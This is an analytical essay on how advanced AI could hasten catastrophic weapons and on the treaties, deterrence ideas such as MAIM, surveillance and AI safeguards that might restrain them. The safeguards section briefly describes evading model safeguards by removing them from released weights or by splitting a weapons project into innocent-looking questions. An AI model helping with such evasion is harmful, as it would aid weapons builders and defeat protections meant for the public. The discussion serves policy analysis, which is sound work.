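Robots are improving, but they are still few and clumsy. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production has been doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, but production of these has been doubling only every eight years.

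*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Binder thinks the machinery is already good enough and lacks only a competent controller. He points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so a machine under skilled control can do delicate work. He argues that AI able to do every remote office job could also operate such machines, because some of those jobs demand spatial reasoning and quick reactions. If he is right, Martin's doubts about automating hazardous nuclear work would have less force soon after such AI arrived.

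Making the robots would still take years. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take as little as 6 months. Supplies of the precision gears in robot joints currently limit world production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

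Ten million robots working day and night could replace roughly 40 million people on 40-hour weeks, but billions of people do physical work. Denain and Rivière give lower figures than Binder's tens of millions, partly because they assume ordinary human managers run the expansion and they leave out most of the effect of robots building robots. They concede that this effect would eventually become crucial.

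In 2023, researchers reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made about 40 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists then argued that its software had misread the measurements and that none of the materials were new. The robots ran the experiments quickly, but people still had to work out what the results meant.

Automation would help more where equipment is cheaper. A company could buy a hundred scanning probe microscopes and have AI run them at once, which might greatly speed up the search for reliable ways to place atoms, but nobody is likely to build a hundred copies of the National Ignition Facility. Automated experiments could therefore help nanotechnology more than large-scale laser fusion, provided that AI could recognise when an experiment had gone wrong.

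### What the published dates assume

Forecasts for these weapons seem to disagree by decades, but they are often about different things.

| Forecast | What it dates | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | All three classes of weapon | 10 to 30 years | They wait for transformative AI |
| Pimpale | Ability to disarm a rival | 2 to 5 years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, in a scenario set in 2032–2038 | AI makes the equipment far cheaper |
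| Snodin | Advanced nanotechnology | 4–5% chance by 2040 | Most of the chance depends on AI |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of technological progress | Within a decade of AI matching human researchers | Extra thinking can make up for slow experiments |
| Binder | First doubling of total production | Several years after AI can do all human work | Robots can do all physical work |
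| Narayanan | AI's transformative effects on society | Over decades | People and institutions adapt at human speed |

Only Pimpale describes a particular weapon system and estimates how long it would take to build. Martin's range is a guess about AI, and the Forethought paper does not specify which technologies would make up its century of progress. Most of these forecasts also depend on when powerful AI arrives, so they would shift together if it came earlier or later. The several forecasts that point to the 2030s therefore do not independently confirm one another.

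A weapon's timetable starts when capable AI arrives. Suppose AI becomes able to do all the desk work of a weapons programme in 2030, and the programme would otherwise have taken ten years, six of them spent on desk work. A government that started at once would have a tested weapon in 2034 at the earliest. If it took two years to decide and find the money, the date would be 2036. Building a Western factory might add another two years, so the country would have its first few weapons in 2038, eight years after the AI arrived.

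Several of those steps could overlap in an emergency, and robots might shorten the physical work. The whole process could also take much longer. The calculation assumes the experiments succeed, but those for pure fusion weapons and nanofactories may never succeed.

Nuclear anti-satellite weapons and larger arsenals of existing warheads do not need to wait for AI at all.

### Signs that an obstacle is falling

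Better AI scores on software tests would be weak evidence of how close most of these weapons are. Physical signs would be more informative, and other countries could see some of them by satellite.

| Weapon | Missing capability | Limiting stage | Observable early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger nuclear arsenals | Faster production of warheads and missiles, and eventually more fissile material | Production | New or enlarged warhead plants, with robots doing the hazardous work |
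| Pure fusion weapons | A compact way to ignite fusion fuel | Experiment | Fusion output rising sharply while the machines become smaller |
| Disarming first strike | Dependable tracking of submarines and mobile missiles, and cheap interceptors | Production and deployment | Thousands of interceptors in orbit, or large fleets of underwater drones |
| Nanoweapons | Fast, reliable assembly of molecules into working machines | Experiment | An independent laboratory builds a moving part by mechanosynthesis, or a protein machine builds a stiff one |
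| Nuclear anti-satellite weapon | None for the major nuclear powers | Deployment | A suspicious satellite launched into an unusual orbit |
| Giant mirrors and solar-powered lasers | Large-scale construction in space | Production | Robots assemble structures much larger than the International Space Station |
| Large asteroid | The ability to move and steer kilometre-sized asteroids | Deployment | Mining companies begin changing the orbits of large asteroids |

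## Who would want such weapons, and what could stop them?

No government would gain from killing everyone, including its own people, and there is no public sign that any has tried. But governments have built weapons they could hardly have used, and fear of a rival can make a reckless project seem sensible. Treaties work best when they limit things that other countries can count or detect, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions. No treaty specifically covers molecular machines, and the nuclear treaties are losing political support.

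### Why build a weapon nobody could use?

A state might want a doomsday weapon even if it would never gain from using it, because the threat could deter an attack. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a device, protected deep underground, whose only function was to destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn supposed it might cost $10 billion.

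Kahn thought this "doomsday machine" would be frightening, persuasive, fairly cheap and very hard for an enemy to stop, all qualities he wanted in a deterrent. But he rejected it because nobody could control it, and if deterrence failed even once, it would kill everyone. As far as anyone knows, neither superpower built one, but a weaker state that expected to be conquered might build one.

Such a machine would deter only enemies who knew about it. Yet the Soviet Union kept quiet about Perimeter, its system for retaliating after its leaders had died. It entered service in 1985, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on it, said its purpose was partly to calm Soviet leaders. Perimeter could serve that purpose even in secret, because leaders who were sure of being able to retaliate later would have less reason to launch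 on a doubtful warning.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to explain. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly built the largest programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on plague and smallpox, which can spread from person to person and might have spread back into the Soviet Union. Because the programme was secret, it could not deter anyone either. Some Soviet officials apparently believed the United States was cheating too, and many scientists and managers owed their careers to the work.

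The programme is good evidence that a state may spend decades on weapons of doubtful military value. It is weaker evidence that a state would build a weapon its own people could not survive, since people can be vaccinated against smallpox. It also shows that a weapon can kill without anyone deciding to use it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A weapon that copied itself could do far more harm if it escaped.

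### Fear of falling behind

A government may risk everyone's survival if it thinks the alternative is defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They argue that officials in an AI race might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of disaster if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

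Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include a former head of Google, are writing about losing control of AI. The same reasoning applies to any weapon that might escape its makers. If n countries each run an independent risk p of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If three countries each pose a 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 27 per cent. Each government sees only the risk it adds, and may think its restraint would achieve little if the others continued.

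Rivals might also attack before a weapon is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, which suggests that fear of a rival's weapons does not always lead to a preventive attack.

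Writing about military AI, Maas and colleagues argue that the adoption of a new weapon is less inevitable than it appears in advance, because armed forces face practical and political obstacles and international norms can restrain them. But they also find that most states developing military AI have not agreed to any firm limits on it.

### People who want mass death

Deterrence does little to stop people who welcome destruction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader predicted an apocalyptic war, released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured over 5,000, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The cult also wanted nuclear weapons and looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Australia. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, but it never came close to making a bomb.

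Aum's failure supports the view that fissile material is the main barrier to nuclear terrorism, but it is less reassuring about weapons that need no rare material. Martin calls the possible result a "permanently vulnerable world", in which highly destructive weapons have spread so widely that somebody can always use them. Beckstead (2014) warns in *Unprecedented technological risks* that distributed manufacturing, which would let people make complex goods almost anywhere, could spread nuclear weapons much more widely, though it would not supply the uranium or plutonium.

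### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom turned this worry into a general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been helpful or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He sets the bar for "devastation" far below extinction, at an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

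Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, governments have a limited ability to prevent crimes, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he thinks nobody can be confident that it is false.

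In Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, the danger comes from individuals. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb, and common materials might have been enough. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world today. Laws and punishments might stop most of them, but a few successful attacks each year would make cities uninhabitable.

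In another case, "safe first strike", the danger comes from governments. Suppose a country expects to lose a million people if it attacks first and b million if its enemy does. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability q, waiting has an expected cost of q × b. A government that cared only about its own losses would attack when

q > a/b.

If a government expected to lose 100 million of its people if it was attacked and 80 million if it attacked first, attacking first would reduce its expected losses only if it was more than 80 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If new technology cut the losses from attacking first to 5 million, a probability of just over 5 per cent would be enough. The enemy can do the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to attack. In practice, leaders might also care about the people they would kill, or doubt the estimate of 5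 million.

Bostrom considers several remedies, including slowing dangerous research and reducing the number of people who want to do harm. He thinks stronger global governance could deal with the "safe first strike" scenario, while "easy nukes" would require extremely effective preventive policing. To show what that might involve, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

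### Objections to total surveillance

Bostrom acknowledges that a dictatorship could use this system to prevent opposition permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Martin describes a gradual version, in which governments start watching people for a good reason and then extend the surveillance to other purposes. He rates lasting global totalitarianism low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity. He adds that stopping terrorists and preventing this "mission creep" can require opposite policies.

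Mistakes would be a problem even under a well-meaning government. If 1,000 people in a population of 8 billion were plotting mass murder, and the system caught them all but wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 each year, it would flag 80,000 innocent people, or 80 for every plotter. Officers could investigate that many people, but a higher error rate would soon overwhelm them.

The system would also leave out the most capable builders, governments, which are unlikely to let outsiders watch their weapons laboratories. Surveillance of citizens would therefore do nothing about an arms race. It is probably also unnecessary for nuclear weapons, because inspectors can watch the much smaller number of places that handle uranium and plutonium. The case for watching everyone would be strongest for a weapon that people could make at home from ordinary materials, but no weapon of this kind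 exists yet.

### Inspecting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain may keep theirs but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

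The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed statement, as the previous two had, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. According to diplomats cited in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on criticising Iran, and Iran objected both to this and to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

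Negotiators had already weakened the text considerably, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*. They had removed expressions of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for American and Russian talks on a successor to New START. The treaty and its inspections continue without an agreed statement, but experts cited in the article said the treaty's legitimacy had suffered.

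Inspectors can verify declared nuclear material by measuring it, sealing containers and installing cameras. Proving that a country has no secret plant is much harder, though satellite images and reports from other governments help. AI-assisted research could make inspections less effective by making enrichment plants easier to hide, or by making possible pure fusion weapons, which would need no enriched uranium or plutonium.

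### After New START

The NPT sets no limit on the size of the five recognised arsenals. New START did limit Russia and the United States, which could each deploy no more than 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

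President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and asked for a new treaty that included China, which refuses to take part. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that limiting only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He had a reasonable point about China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons, which the treaty did not cover, but abandoning the limits did not bring either under control.

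There has been little progress since. In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the nuclear pledge as repeating what Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev said in 1985.

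The United States and Russia can still use satellites to count each other's missile silos, bombers and submarines in port. Under New START, inspectors could also check how many warheads a particular missile carried, which satellites cannot show. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. Fox News reports that each country has roughly 4,000 warheads but deploys only about 1,700, so each could deploy many more without making new ones.

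Automated factories would make this gap more serious. A treaty that counted only missiles would give little warning if a country could make thousands of warheads and missiles within a few months. Negotiators would have to limit production capacity and fissile material too. Inspectors could monitor large factories, although governments would be reluctant to show foreigners how their warheads are made.

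### The ban on nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. It cannot do so until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

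Countries have largely obeyed it anyway, and have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

The test ban is among the easiest controls on nuclear weapons to verify. Its monitoring network measures vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. More than 90 per cent of its 337 planned facilities are working, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It can miss extremely small explosions, and inspectors will have no right to visit a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force.

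By improving simulations, AI could reduce a nuclear power's need to test changes to a familiar warhead, which might make the ban on nuclear testing somewhat less effective. The ban would do more to hold back a pure fusion weapon, because designers have no past tests to draw on, although they could still do a great deal of work in the laboratory.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from placing nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

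The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, so metal rods, lasers and space-based interceptors are generally legal. Missiles that pass through space without being stationed there are also generally legal. When the Soviet Union tested its fractional orbital weapon, the American government did not accuse it of breaking the treaty, because the weapon would come down before completing an orbit. A giant mirror built to burn cities might count as a weapon of mass destruction, but the treaty doesn't define the term.

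Asteroids are another uncertain case, because the treaty bans testing weapons on celestial bodies but does not mention moving those bodies. Using nuclear explosives to steer an asteroid would break the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions in space. China and France never joined that treaty, and its members would have to find a way around it to deflect a dangerous asteroid with nuclear explosives.

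Nobody inspects satellites under the Outer Space Treaty. Other countries can track a satellite and photograph it from nearby, but they may not be able to tell whether it contains a warhead. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a United Nations Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained.

Faster research would make it easier to hide a warhead among many satellites, but not to hide a huge mirror or solar-powered laser. It would be useful to agree on rules requiring regular tracking of asteroids and public notice of every planned change to their orbits before mining companies started moving them routinely.

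### Rules for molecular machines

No treaty deals specifically with weapons made by atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The Biological Weapons Convention was written for living agents and toxins. It might cover self-copying machines made from proteins, but whether it would cover a machine made of diamond is debatable. The convention also has no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union violate it.

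The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology, has published voluntary design guidelines instead. Under these guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment. Suitable machines would depend on artificial materials or outside control, and would use error checks to stop their instructions from changing by accident. A nanofactory does not need to forage, as Phoenix and Drexler argued, so honest manufacturers would lose little by following such rules.

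The guidelines would do more to prevent accidents than to stop a deliberate attack. An inspector could check a declared design but could not easily find a secret one, because the equipment might be small and the materials common. Once self-copying factories existed, their production could grow too quickly for yearly inspections to keep up. Monitoring would be easier now, while only a few laboratories have the skill and specialised microscopes to work on mechanosynthesis. If the route through proteins succeeds, companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous machine designs as well as dangerous germs, but someone would first have to work out how to recognise such designs.

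### Safeguards in AI systems

AI developers can try to stop their models from helping people build weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a tool, developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, that classifies conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or worrying. In preliminary tests it was right 96 per cent of the time. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI formally tracked biological and chemical risks but treated nuclear risks as a subject for further research.

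Such safeguards are hard for outsiders to check because many of the most revealing test questions are classified. Government experts can ask those questions, which is why NNSA's involvement was useful. Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. A group could also evade them by splitting a suspicious project into many innocent-looking questions.

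These measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and other small groups. Nuclear powers can run AI inside their own classified laboratories, as the United States already does.

Hendrycks and colleagues would also restrict the chips that run advanced AI. Sellers would need licences, officials would check where the chips were, and the chips could report their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. Like uranium, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. But Forethought estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs 10,000 chips today would need only ten in three years. A limit on chips could delay small groups, but it would have to become steadily stricter.

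### Could states limit military research?

Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of an agreed pause in AI development. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that no one could reliably verify that a rival had stopped. The same objection applies to a ban on AI-assisted weapons research, because that research might consist of software running in a secret building.

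Agreements about how states use AI may be an easier place to start. Kimball proposes that armed forces regularly report how they use AI in nuclear operations and allow independent audits. He also suggests automatic "firebreaks" to prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Audits could test whether the firebreaks work, but a government might show inspectors one system and use another. Neither audits nor firebreaks would stop its scientists from designing weapons.

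AI inspections might eventually let governments check each other's compliance while revealing fewer secrets. In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the code broke the rules. The system could then be wiped so that it wouldn't retain military or commercial secrets, as a human inspector might. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

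### Deterrence by sabotage

The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is deterrence through the threat of sabotage. If one country seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, countries would avoid trying to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

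Rivals could respond in increasingly serious steps:

1. Spy on the project's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly damage its training runs or make its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb those sites.
5. Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is already credible because large data centres are hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. The researchers recommend putting data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance what each kind of attack would mean.

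If this worked, it would delay every weapon that depended on a decisive lead in AI, including weapons nobody has thought of yet. It would not delay larger arsenals or nuclear anti-satellite weapons, which don't require such a lead.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that the plan has an "observability problem". Governments might not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a pause partly because countries could not verify it, yet their own plan also depends on knowing what rivals are doing. Their plan requires less certainty than a pause, since a government can sabotage a project on suspicion, but doing so could start a war by mistake.

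The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect too. Nuclear retaliation would punish a whole country for an attack it had already made, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack first, and a project that survived could start again. Analysts at RAND have questioned the analogy and warned that preventive attacks on AI projects could escalate. A government might carry out the threat if it thought its rival was about to gain permanent dominance, but the rival would have to decide whether a missile heading for a data centre was part of a larger war.

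Sabotage could fail to slow AI progress if models became efficient enough not to need conspicuous data centres. Copies of a finished system could also survive in many places. The strategy is therefore most useful while the leading projects still depend on a few very large sites, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

### Should defences come first?

Bostrom has long argued for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly would allow a technology with military uses to spread widely if it favours defence, and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

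This test is hard to apply to missile interceptors, because a shield too small to do much against a full attack could still block most of the retaliation against a country that struck first. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and its rival has a shield that can stop 50. If the country fired all its warheads first, the shield would stop only 8 per cent of them. But if the rival attacked first and destroyed nine-tenths of the arsenal, only 60 warheads would remain, and the shield could stop 83 per cent of them.

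The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this problem in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences and banned those based in space. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because it wanted protection from countries such as North Korea. Other defences would make deterrence safer, or at least would help an attacker less.

| Defence | What it protects against | How much it would help an attacker |
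|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptors | Missiles in flight | A lot, because they could stop a weakened retaliation |
| Deep shelters for whole populations | Blast and fallout | Somewhat, if leaders came to believe their people would survive |
| Quieter submarines and more secure launch orders | A disarming first strike | Little, unless the owner also had a way to disarm its enemy |
| Spare satellites and several kinds of early warning | Sudden loss of warning | Little, and they give leaders more time to check an alarm |
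| Plans for growing food with less sunlight | Nuclear winter | Little, because cities would still burn |
| Infrared searches for self-copying machines | A replicator spreading in the wild | Little, though the satellites could also be used for spying |
| Spacecraft that move asteroids | Natural impacts | A lot, because they could also steer an asteroid towards the Earth |

Governments could develop several of the safer defences without waiting for AI. Spare satellites and food plans would also help after accidents, solar storms or volcanic eruptions, so the money would not be wasted even if the weapons never appeared. Defences against nanoweapons are harder to plan because nobody knows what the weapons would be made of or how quickly they would spread.

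A small missile defence might still be worth having against an accidental launch or an attack by North Korea. The 1972 treaty was meant to make small defences safe by limiting each permitted site to 100 interceptors. The limit gave rivals years of warning, because building thousands more interceptors would have taken that long. If automated factories could build them in a few months, the limit would have to cover the factories as well.
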